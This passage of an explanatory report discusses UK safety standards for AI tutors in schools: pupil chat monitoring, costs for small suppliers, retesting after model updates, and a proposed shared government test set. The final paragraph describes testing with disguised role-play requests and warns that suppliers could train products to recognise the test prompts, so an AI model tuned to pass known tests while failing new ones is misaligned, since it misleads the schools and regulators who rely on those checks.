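Heavy monitoring could also weaken the protection it is meant to provide. A pupil who knows that the school may read her conversations might take a personal question to an ordinary chatbot at home, where no alert would reach anyone who knows her. But keeping the monitoring secret would be dishonest, and the children's code that the standards cite requires services to tell children clearly when someone is tracking them. Schools could reduce the risk of driving pupils away by explaining what triggers an alert and who will see it.

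Small suppliers carry the heaviest burden relative to their size. Under the standards, the supplier of a product that pupils use should publish a crisis protocol, take advice from child mental health experts, write a child-development impact plan and give technical staff safety training. Large companies can spread these costs over thousands of schools, but a university spin-off with one good algebra tutor lacks comparable resources. In January 2026, the Education Secretary named Microsoft and Pearson among the organisations working with the government to meet the standards (Department for Education, *Education Secretary speech at Bett UK Conference*).

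The supplier's tests also go out of date. OpenAI's release notes list updates to its Instant models in February and May 2026 that changed the style of replies in both ChatGPT and the service other companies build on. Each update could alter how the tutor handles a role-play prompt, so a careful supplier would rerun its tests. Running 300 disguised requests and 300 honest ones would cost little in computing, but someone still has to write them and check the judge model's verdicts.

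The department could reduce this work by maintaining a shared set of tests as part of its certification scheme. It would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, because otherwise suppliers could train their products to recognise the test prompts, and those products could still fail when a pupil invented a new character.
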